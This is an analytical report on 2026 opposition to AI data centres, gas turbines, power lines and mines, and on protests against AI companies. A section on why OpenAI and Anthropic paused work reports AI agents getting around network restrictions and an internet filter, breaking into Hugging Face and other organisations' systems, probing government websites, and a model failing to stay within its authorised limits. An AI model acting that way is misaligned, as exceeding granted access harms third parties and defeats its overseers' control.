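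Southaven's mayor expected the project to create more than 100 jobs and bring in about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, county and schools. One alderman told Scientific American, "It's hard for any community to just say no."

On 30 July, just before the first turbines reached their one-year limit, the state and xAI's subsidiary agreed a timetable for removing all 69 temporary turbines. xAI may not add more. Eleven had to stop in August, and *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (Bennett, 2026) reported that the company had switched off 11 by the end of the month. Another 16 must stop by the end of December, including 13 that got extra time because the permanent plant was late.

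The other 42 may run into 2027, the last of them until mid-July. They account for about two-thirds of the temporary plant's capacity and are among the dirtier machines. The 14 turbines with catalytic controls, which remove pollutants from the exhaust, are all due to stop in December. For the other 42, the only control the inventory lists is purified water, which operators inject to cool the flame and reduce the nitrogen oxide it forms.

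### What residents measured

Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant, put up three air monitors at her home. Over four months, they recorded fine-particle levels above the federal daily health standard about a third of the time. The monitors could not show how much of the pollution came from the turbines.

Residents of South Memphis ran a larger project with a local campaign group and CEEJH, an environmental health organisation. *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* (Stephenson, 2026) reports that the area had lacked a government monitor for more than a decade. The residents' sensors measured fine particles at three sites from November 2025 to March 2026. Average levels exceeded the federal annual standard of 9 micrograms per cubic metre at every time of day, and the average at one site was above 15.

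The county health department objected that regulators do not accept readings from these low-cost sensors. The researchers had tested them beside an approved monitor for a month and followed federal guidance on correcting the data, which answers part of the objection. The bigger problems with using the results against xAI are that four winter months may not represent a year and that the sensors cannot distinguish turbine exhaust from the pollution of a refinery, another power plant or traffic. CEEJH plans to add wind data, which should help locate the sources.

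The residents' data are therefore good evidence that people near the turbines breathe bad air, but they don't do much to show that the turbines are the main cause. The health department planned to reopen a monitoring station in South Memphis, which may have been a response to the data.

An acoustics firm estimated that low-frequency noise from the Southaven plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. Residents complained that they could not sleep despite the site's $7 million sound wall, and some have filed a separate class action over lost sleep and falling property values.

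### The NAACP lawsuit

The NAACP's case depends on whether dozens of turbines on trailers make up one stationary power plant. If they do, xAI needed a permit under the federal Clean Air Act before it built or ran them. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose fines, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice and SELC represent the NAACP in the case.

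The plaintiffs first estimated that 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Their estimate has risen to more than 5,000 tons as the plant has grown, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Both figures are potential emissions, the usual legal test for a permit. Actual emissions would be lower if some turbines stood idle or ran below full power.

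In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the lawsuit threatened national security by trying to cut off power for AI that supports military operations. The Pentagon uses a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, for intelligence and targeting.

Judge Debra Brown let the department join on 19 October but refused to dismiss the case. She found that Congress meant to let citizens sue even when governments decline to enforce the law, as Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reported. She also wrote that the national security concerns were irrelevant to the case, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

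On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, that the NAACP has standing to sue, and that citizen lawsuits of this kind are constitutional. xAI has lost what looked like its main defence, but Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

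MDEQ has not changed its position. It pointed out that it is not a party to the case and that the order does not bind it (Mississippi Today, *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*). By the end of October, Brown had still not ruled on the NAACP's May request for an immediate halt to the turbines. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

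That request matters far more than any fine. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). If the court counted one violation a day, a full year of fines would total about $45 million. xAI would earn that in little more than a day from Anthropic, which has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites.

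So far the protests and lawsuits have reduced the number of turbines in Memphis and may have helped to win a schedule for removing turbines in Southaven, but they have not shut down either data centre. In late October, Musk announced two more data centres for Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Even if the NAACP wins completely, residents might still live beside a large gas plant, though it would have a permit and stricter limits on pollution.

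The NAACP's president, Derrick Johnson, supports building more AI data centres to keep the country competitive, but he is considering lawsuits against at least three companies besides xAI over pollution, according to REVOLT's *NAACP considers suing AI companies over environmental harm to Black communities*. The xAI case is an attempt to reduce local harm, and making the company install better pollution controls would hardly affect what its models can do.

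### Power lines and other gas plants

Developers that wait for grid power can face different opponents. The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a planned 67-mile power line across three Maryland counties. In 2023, PJM, which runs the region's grid, chose the energy company PSEG to build it, as old power plants were closing and data centres in Northern Virginia were using more electricity. Many landowners objected that they would lose farmland to serve data centres in another state, and refused to let surveyors onto their land.

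PSEG sued the landowners, and in June 2025 a federal judge ordered the first group to allow surveys. The state's utility regulator scheduled its decision for February 2027, four months before PJM wanted the line in service. The landowners have not defeated the project, but that schedule leaves almost no time to build the line.

Opponents defeated a proposed gas plant in Pittsylvania County, Virginia. The developer Balico wanted to build a 3,500-megawatt plant with a large data centre campus beside it. Residents objected to the pollution and the loss of rural land, and in April 2025 the county's supervisors refused the rezoning. The vote stopped both the plant and the data centres because they were part of one proposal.

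In Cochise County, Arizona, SpaceX wants to build a $50 billion campus beside a coal and gas plant that had been due to retire by 2028. The company told residents that its investment could expand the plant from about one gigawatt to more than six, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX hid behind another name in the Arizona desert*. About 2,400 people have signed a petition against the project, and the county's planning commission scheduled a hearing for 9 December 2026. Rejecting the project might let the existing plant close as well as prevent its expansion.

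### Minerals and mine protests

Data centres need copper for wiring and power equipment, rare earths for the magnets in fans and hard drives, and gallium for some chips. Their backup batteries often contain lithium. The grid and power plants that supply them also need copper.

AI accounts for a small share of demand for most of these materials. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that by 2030 data centres of all kinds could need copper equal to about 2% of world demand, rare earths equal to a little over 3%, and gallium equal to about 11%. These estimates leave out new power lines, so AI's full share of copper demand is somewhat higher. But grids as a whole use several times as much copper as data centres, mostly for other customers.

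Electric cars are the main source of demand for lithium. SpaceX's Arizona campus would have 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries, about as much as 400,000 electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. But drivers bought more than 17 million electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, in 2024.

Some of the largest recent mine protests were unrelated to AI. In October 2023 Panama approved a new contract for Cobre Panamá, a mine that produced more than 1% of the world's copper. Protesters blocked roads for weeks, angry about the contract's terms, corruption and damage to forests and water. The Supreme Court ruled the contract unconstitutional that November and the mine stopped production. It was still shut two years later.

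Rio Tinto planned to mine lithium in Serbia's Jadar valley, mainly for electric-car batteries. Protesters opposed the mine because they feared it would ruin farmland and water supplies. The government revoked the project's licences in January 2022. After a court ruling, it revived the project in July 2024, which set off more protests. Rio Tinto shelved its plans in November 2025.

AI played no part in either protest, so counting them as opposition to AI would be misleading. They do show that protesters can keep large amounts of metal off the market for years. Gallium is different because producers mostly extract it while refining aluminium ore, which leaves few, if any, gallium mines to block. The main danger to its supply is dependence on China.

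### How long replacements take

The cost of a successful protest depends heavily on what it stops. A developer can look for another data centre site immediately, and Tract took three months to announce a replacement for its blocked project in Arizona. Power and minerals usually take much longer:

| What is needed | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre, built from scratch | Up to two years | Musk, in Scientific American |
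| A data centre powered by converted jet engines | About two years | Rystad Energy, in Soha |
| Some large gas turbines | More than five years' wait | Oak Ridge, in The Vanguard USA |
| A new transmission line in a rich country | Four to eight years | IEA |
| A new mine | More than 16 years on average | IEA |

These figures do not all start from the same point. The IEA measures a mine from discovery of the deposit to first production, so a company that already has a well-studied deposit may need much less time. Existing mines can also expand, and Cobre Panamá could reopen sooner than anyone could build a new mine. The estimate for a data centre assumes power is available. A developer that loses a site with a grid connection may find new land in weeks but then wait years for electricity.

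Blocking a power line can therefore delay data centres for longer than blocking one of the buildings. Blocking a line can also push developers towards burning gas on site, nearer to people's homes.

Mines take the longest to replace, but losing one would probably do little to slow AI. Metals trade on world markets, and copper is a tiny part of a data centre's cost, so AI companies can pay more for it without changing their plans. Grid operators and carmakers have tighter budgets, so they would be more likely to build less. That could weaken national resilience while leaving catastrophic AI risk about the same.

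## Protests against AI companies

Most opponents of data centres, gas plants and mines want to protect a particular place. A smaller movement wants AI companies to stop building more powerful models anywhere, because its members fear that such a model could escape human control and cause human extinction. They would presumably object to a new frontier model even if it ran on clean power in a data centre far from where anyone lives.

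Protesters against AI companies have much less leverage than residents fighting a rezoning. A county board can refuse permission for a building, but companies don't need any US official's approval to train a new model. Protesters outside OpenAI's office therefore have to persuade the company or persuade a government to pass a new law.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter inspired PauseAI's name, and the institute is now the group's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

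PauseAI wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. It proposes an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would let companies train such systems only if they could guarantee safety. The pause could last a very long time, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

The group's members march, petition and lobby politicians, all within the law. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of one of its conferences, describes lobbying training and local organisers who recruit at festivals and keep contacting their representatives until they get an answer.

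PauseAI has chapters in several countries, and Holly Elmore leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's own account, the chapter got 63 UK politicians to sign an open letter that year and helped to organise a march of more than 300 people. Its largest protest before then had drawn fewer than 50.

### Stop AI and the OpenAI blockade

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, started Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out."

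Stop AI also demands more than PauseAI does. It wants a permanent international ban on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental work. The group is small, loosely organised and based in the San Francisco Bay Area. About 20 people came to its press conference after one of its organisers was sentenced to jail.

That sentence was for a blockade on 22 February 2025. Stop AI members locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat in front of it, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. Police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. When they refused to move, police cited them and cut the chains. It was a Saturday, and OpenAI's models run in data centres elsewhere, so the blockade probably interrupted very little work.

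In June 2026 a jury convicted one of the protesters, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of four offences, including trespassing and interfering with a business (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026). Stuart Russell, a prominent Berkeley AI researcher who has long warned about the technology, had testified as an expert witness. Kaufmyn said she was surprised that the jury still found her guilty on every count.

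Kaufmyn's lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge then dismissed the business-interference charge because of concerns about free speech (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. She may be the first sentenced to jail after a trial, but officers had already booked Reichstadter into San Francisco County Jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

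The prosecutions gave Stop AI some of its best publicity. In November 2025 a member of its defence team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. But the trial showed that juries may convict protesters even after hearing an eminent scientist explain the protesters' worries.

### Hunger strikes and boycotts

In autumn 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Michaël Trazzi, who later helped to organise marches in San Francisco, did the same outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did too. Neither company agreed to pause.

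Trazzi's demand reappeared in 2026 as the main demand of a campaign called Stop the AI Race. The campaign wants the head of every major AI company to promise a pause if every other major company credibly does the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). The novelist Robin Sloan joined the campaign's march from OpenAI to Anthropic on 11 July because he admired how precise this demand was.

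A company could make that promise without falling behind, since it would have to stop only when its rivals did. That answers the usual objection that a company which pauses alone lets a less careful one take the lead. But if one company refuses, perhaps in another country, all the others are free to continue. Even if every company made the promise, they would need some way to check that nobody was training a model in secret.

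Boycotts have played a smaller part. Members of QuitGPT, which urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, joined a San Francisco march in March 2026. Boycotts are not very well suited to people worried about catastrophic risk, because customers who leave OpenAI can easily switch to another frontier developer. A boycott might punish one company for its conduct, but it would slow the industry only if many customers gave up AI altogether or moved to companies that don't build frontier models.

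### The marches of 2026

Protests against AI companies became larger and more frequent in 2026, but turnout varied a lot:

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta | More than 300 | Chief executives publicly support a pause |
| March | San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200 | Companies pause if all the others do |
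| 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall, San Francisco | Two dozen or more | A pause and a global treaty |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI | A freeze and laws from Congress |
| 21 November | BBC to Downing Street, London | Hundreds | A halt to frontier models and tighter regulation |

The February figure comes from PauseAI (2026), which called the march the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) claimed that thousands took part. The lower number is easier to believe because organisers seldom undercount their own march. The March figure comes from Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). For September, Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported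 dozens of marchers, and Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reported about two dozen.

All of these protests were small compared with the July weekend of 142 protests against data centres. The October walkout reached 50 cities and campuses, but some of its rallies were probably tiny, judging by the turnout outside OpenAI.

The protesters also have very different worries. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling the February marchers that they had come out of concern for safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity. Pull the Plug, which helped organise that march and planned another in London for 5 December, objects to copyright theft, misinformation and the spread of data centres. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions founded Irreplaceable,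 which ran the October walkout. One sign outside OpenAI that day read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

A broad coalition draws more protesters, but a head count then overstates how many want a halt because they fear extinction. The November march gives a better estimate of their number. PauseAI UK organised it, and Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) describes placards that were mostly about AGI and extinction. The protesters interviewed in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* said they came because of the same concerns. A group that once struggled to attract 50 people can now attract hundreds without relying on other causes.

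Protesters have also started turning from companies to governments. The February march in London went past company offices, while the November march ended near the prime minister's office. In September, marchers in San Francisco finished at City Hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency. Kaufmyn said Stop AI was also shifting its focus to governments, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

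Some people still protest against the companies directly. On 10 August, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police arrested them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). That spring, protesters had also gathered every day outside the Oakland court where Elon Musk was suing OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes them as peaceful and critical of both sides.

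### Threats and attacks

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to stay inside. Callers had told police that Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The group expelled him and, after he disappeared, warned the police and OpenAI. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

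On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texas man. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company and also tried to set fire to a related business. Local prosecutors added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026). Nobody was hurt. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and details about the man's mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had ruled on his guilt at that stage.

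Two days after the attack, somebody fired a gun near the same house. *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (The Next Web, 2026) reported two arrests. *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the authorities attributed only the first incident to hatred of AI. The gunfire therefore does not belong in a count of anti-AI violence unless evidence of an anti-AI motive turns up.

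The man charged over the first attack had used both protest groups' online forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and said he had posted 34 messages on its public server in about two years, attended no events and held no role. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. After the attack a moderator began deleting his posts, as is routine when PauseAI bans someone, but stopped when the group realised investigators might need them.

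Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argues that frightened people are more dangerous when alone, and that a peaceful movement gives them something useful to do. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping groups that want regulation together with people who want to destroy technology.

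Weiss-Blatt's worry is reasonable, since one person with links to the movement allegedly threatened murder and another allegedly attempted it. But two cases cannot show whether the groups make violence more likely. People already inclined to violence may look for groups that share their fears. The groups may also talk some of them out of it, and nobody would normally hear about those cases.

The attack hurt PauseAI in the short term. Elmore was on her way to a peaceful demonstration at the US Capitol and meetings with members of Congress, but had to keep answering questions about a man she had never worked with. Research on other movements suggests that radical acts can help or harm moderate groups.

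### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026

Protesters had spent years asking AI companies to pause, and in 2026 two companies paused some of their work. The companies attributed the pauses to security incidents and internal tests.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, got around network restrictions during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August.

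Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got past an internet filter during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Neither report attributes it to protesters. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model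 after internal safety tests* (2026).

The dates alone cannot show whether protest contributed to the two pauses. Stop the AI Race marched on OpenAI on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began, and again on 17 September, three days before the filter failed. The timing of the marches could suggest that they led to both pauses.

The pauses fit the companies' own explanation better. The protesters wanted all developers to jointly stop building frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped particular kinds of training and testing while they improved their safeguards, and OpenAI restarted its large training run without any agreement from its rivals.

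The incidents probably encouraged protest as well. The September march came after OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, and the November march in London followed months of similar news. If the same incidents led companies to pause and people to march, pauses and protests would coincide even if neither caused the other.

Protesters have a slightly better claim to have influenced what executives say. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for external evaluators in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. These proposals resemble what Trazzi and others had been demanding. But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, OpenAI promised to match that, and neither promise requires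 a company to stop training.

The companies' accounts are not conclusive, because executives have little reason to admit that protesters influenced them. The best evidence of outside pressure would be emails or board minutes, written before a pause, in which managers discussed the protests or feared that staff would leave because of them. Lawsuits and official investigations sometimes uncover such records.

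Comparing companies could also help show why they paused. If two developers had similar incidents and only the one facing protests paused, pressure would be a more likely explanation. In 2026 protesters targeted both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both had serious incidents, so comparing them can't show whether protests or incidents led to their pauses.

Protests may be most likely to work by influencing employees, since a company can ignore two dozen people on the pavement more easily than the loss of its researchers. The September marchers urged staff at both companies to resign and push for international limits. If employees cited the protests in their resignation letters and their company then changed its policy, that would be much stronger evidence that protests work than anything the marches have produced so far.

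## What opponents object to, and whether it is panic

Critics often dismiss the campaigns against data centres as panic. Alex Pfeiffer, a former White House communications official, called the opposition a "moral panic" in the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026). If he is right, towns are turning away investment for fear of harms that barely exist.

Sociologists use the term more precisely. Stanley Cohen made it famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which examined the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, mods and rockers, in seaside towns in the 1960s. Newspapers exaggerated the fights, and the public came to see the young people as a threat to society. *Moral Panics* (1994), by Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, lists five signs of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards whoever people blame, wide agreement that the threat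 is real, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility, meaning concern flares up suddenly and may fade just as fast.

Opponents of data centres are plainly concerned, hostile and in agreement with one another, but so are the supporters of any popular cause, including a justified one. Whether this is a panic therefore depends on whether their claims are false, whether their response is out of proportion to the harm, and whether their concern fades.

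### How many people object

Most Americans now say they don't want a data centre near them. The spring figures in the table come from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Gallup's sample size comes from Bonifield (2026). The summer figures come from the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) and a Heatmap Pro poll reported in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). For the autumn, the CNBC poll figures come from UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, and the last row comes from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose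 Local Data Center Construction*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Opposed to one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | 65% |
| University of Virginia | Published 17 June | Over 3,200 adults | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro, in NationofChange | 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% |
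| Pew Research Center | August | Adults | 60% "not too" or "not at all" comfortable |
| CNBC, in UA.News | 14–18 October | About 500 registered voters | 63% |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published 23 November | Voters | 57% |

The wording of the question makes a big difference. An earlier Annenberg survey, which also ended in March, found only 49% opposed. Annenberg lets people say they neither support nor oppose a data centre, and a quarter did so in the summer. Gallup (2026) asked whether people would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, with no middle option, so some of its 71% probably had no firm view. The share who strongly object varies less, at 48% in Gallup's poll, 45% in Virginia's and 44% in Annenberg's.

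Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reported in April that about 40% of people in a Harvard-MIT survey supported a data centre in their area and about 32% opposed one.

Every pollster that repeated a question found opposition rising. When Heatmap first asked in 2025, 43% of voters said they would support a nearby data centre and 42% would oppose one, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. Opposition then rose 33 points in a year. Change Research (2026) found that opposition to building data centres across the country rose from 14% in March 2025 to 53% in April 2026.

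### The reasons people give

In April 2026 Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centres' heavy use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned the quality of life nearby, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%. In the University of Virginia's survey, the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment".

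Quinnipiac's results are less informative about motives because it offered opponents only three reasons to choose from, and concern about AI was not one of them. Electricity costs came first at 72%, followed by water use at 64% and noise at 41%.

People's choices in a survey can also reveal what matters to them. About two-thirds of the people in the Harvard-MIT poll expected a data centre to raise local electricity prices, but worries about the community's quality of life counted twice as much as prices in their decisions. When Public First (2026), a polling company, asked people to choose between different data centres, water use influenced their choices more than the number of permanent jobs.

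*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) studied 798 Reddit posts and more than 100,000 comments on them. It used a language model to sort the posts into for, against and neutral, then grouped opponents' arguments by topic. Resource use and scarcity made up 42.8%, secrecy and disputed decisions on where to build 34.2%, general political opposition 13%, and the accountability of politicians and companies 8%.

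Reddit posts against data centres outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to 1, but the labelling rules probably inflated that ratio. They required the model to label any post that reported the rejection of a data centre as "against", even if its author had only shared the news. Reddit users are also unrepresentative of the public. The study is more useful for showing that secrecy, which the polls mostly did not ask about, angers people almost as much as water and power do.

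### Data centres or AI

Andy Masley, an independent writer who challenges exaggerated claims about AI's environmental impact, thinks opponents mean what they say and are mostly angry about the data centres themselves. Vox has argued that data centres stand for a wider distrust of AI. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) similarly calls them a stand-in for anxieties about AI, jobs and inequality.

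Answers to Gallup's open-ended question support Masley. Between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI itself, depending on how far Gallup's two AI categories overlap. Masley adds that very few people gave reasons resembling those of AI safety campaigners. Hatred of technology companies doesn't explain much of the opposition either, since only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are popular.

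The Annenberg surveys provide better evidence because they tracked both opinions over the same four months. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. Heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about it than people who never used it, but they were nearly as likely to oppose a local data centre (60%, compared with 64% of non-users). Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement in CNBC's poll, nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress wrote rules, but more opposed a data centre within ten miles of home than supported one.

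Over a longer period, people's views of AI did get worse. Quinnipiac found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) notes that technology leaders' own warnings of mass unemployment have given critics more arguments. Masley acknowledges that "AI data centers" poll worse than traditional ones. But when Change Research asked half its sample about data centres without mentioning AI, support was only slightly higher.

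Both explanations are probably partly right. Distrust of AI gives people little reason to put up with a data centre, and may make them more willing to believe the worst about one. But distrust doesn't explain why opposition rose so fast in 2026, when views of AI barely changed. Masley admits that his conclusion is convenient for him, and he receives funding from Coefficient Giving, according to Faster, Please!'s *A deep-dive on data centers*. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of AI safety work, so one might expect him to prefer the explanation he rejects.

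### Electricity bills

*The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who blame data centres for rising electricity prices rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026. The common claim that data centres have raised bills by 267% is false. Masley traces it to a Bloomberg article about wholesale prices, which are only part of what a household pays, and says the number came from a single point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. CBS News then presented it as a rise in household bills.

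Data centres can raise electricity bills if other customers have to pay for new power plants and lines, but they can also lower bills because a big new customer shares the utility's fixed costs, such as existing power lines.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states with faster growth in electricity demand since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. This is good evidence that data centres don't always raise bills, but it mostly covers years when the grid had power to spare. Shortages have since raised costs on PJM's grid in the eastern United States. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power plants for 2025–26, which customers across the region pay.

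Virginia has the most data centres of any US state, and they used about 26% of its electricity in 2023, according to Pew. JLARC, the state legislature's research agency, concluded in 2024 that data centres were then paying their full share of costs. It also estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, after adjusting for inflation. In a poll reported by E&E News, support for a local data centre halved if it would add $10 to monthly bills.

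The complaint is therefore strongest where power is scarce and the utility spreads the costs widely. It is weakest where a data centre uses spare capacity or pays for its own connection and power, as Indiana's regulator has tried to ensure.

### Water

Masley's main example of a misleading water story is a New York Times article whose headline said taps ran dry after Meta built next door. Many readers would assume that running the data centre used up the water, but the article was about its construction. His criticism of the headline is fair, but dry taps still harm the neighbours even if construction caused them.

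A data centre's water use depends mostly on its cooling system. Evaporative cooling is cheap but uses a lot of water. Closed-loop systems recirculate the same water, and air cooling needs very little, though both may use more electricity. JLARC found that most data centres in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more.

Sultana and Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond PUE*, compared three projects in Illinois:

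| Project | Expected or permitted water use | What holds the company to it |
|---|---|---|
| Project Cardinal, Yorkville | First 500,000 gallons a day, now 42,500 | Penalties above 71,400 gallons on any day |
| Meta, DeKalb | Up to 200,000 gallons a day | The city reads the meter |
| CyrusOne, Sangamon County | No public limit yet | A stated plan to use closed-loop cooling |

A typical American household uses around 300 gallons of water a day, so Project Cardinal's forecast water use fell from the equivalent of about 1,700 homes to about 140. Residents who objected to the first figure weren't panicking, since it came from the developer, but anyone who still quotes it is using an outdated forecast.

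Accounts of the CyrusOne project differ on whether its opponents are being reasonable. Rinehart (2026), in *The Political Backlash to Data Centers*, found it striking that local people worried about water even though the site would use a closed loop. But Sultana and Ahmed found no public cap or metering arrangement to hold the company to that plan. Rinehart may well be right that the site will use little water, but residents had only the company's word for it.

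Where a data centre gets its water matters as much as how much it uses. Sultana and Ahmed cite an estimate that 40% of US data centres are in areas of high or extreme water stress. Using a few hundred thousand gallons a day may be serious in a town with a shrinking aquifer, even if it would be trivial beside Lake Michigan. Sometimes a data centre replaces a use of the land that needed more water. The developers of the Stratos project in Utah, which Kevin O'Leary backs, claim it will use less water than the farming it replaces, according to Pfeiffer. More than 3,700 people still filed protests over the project's water.

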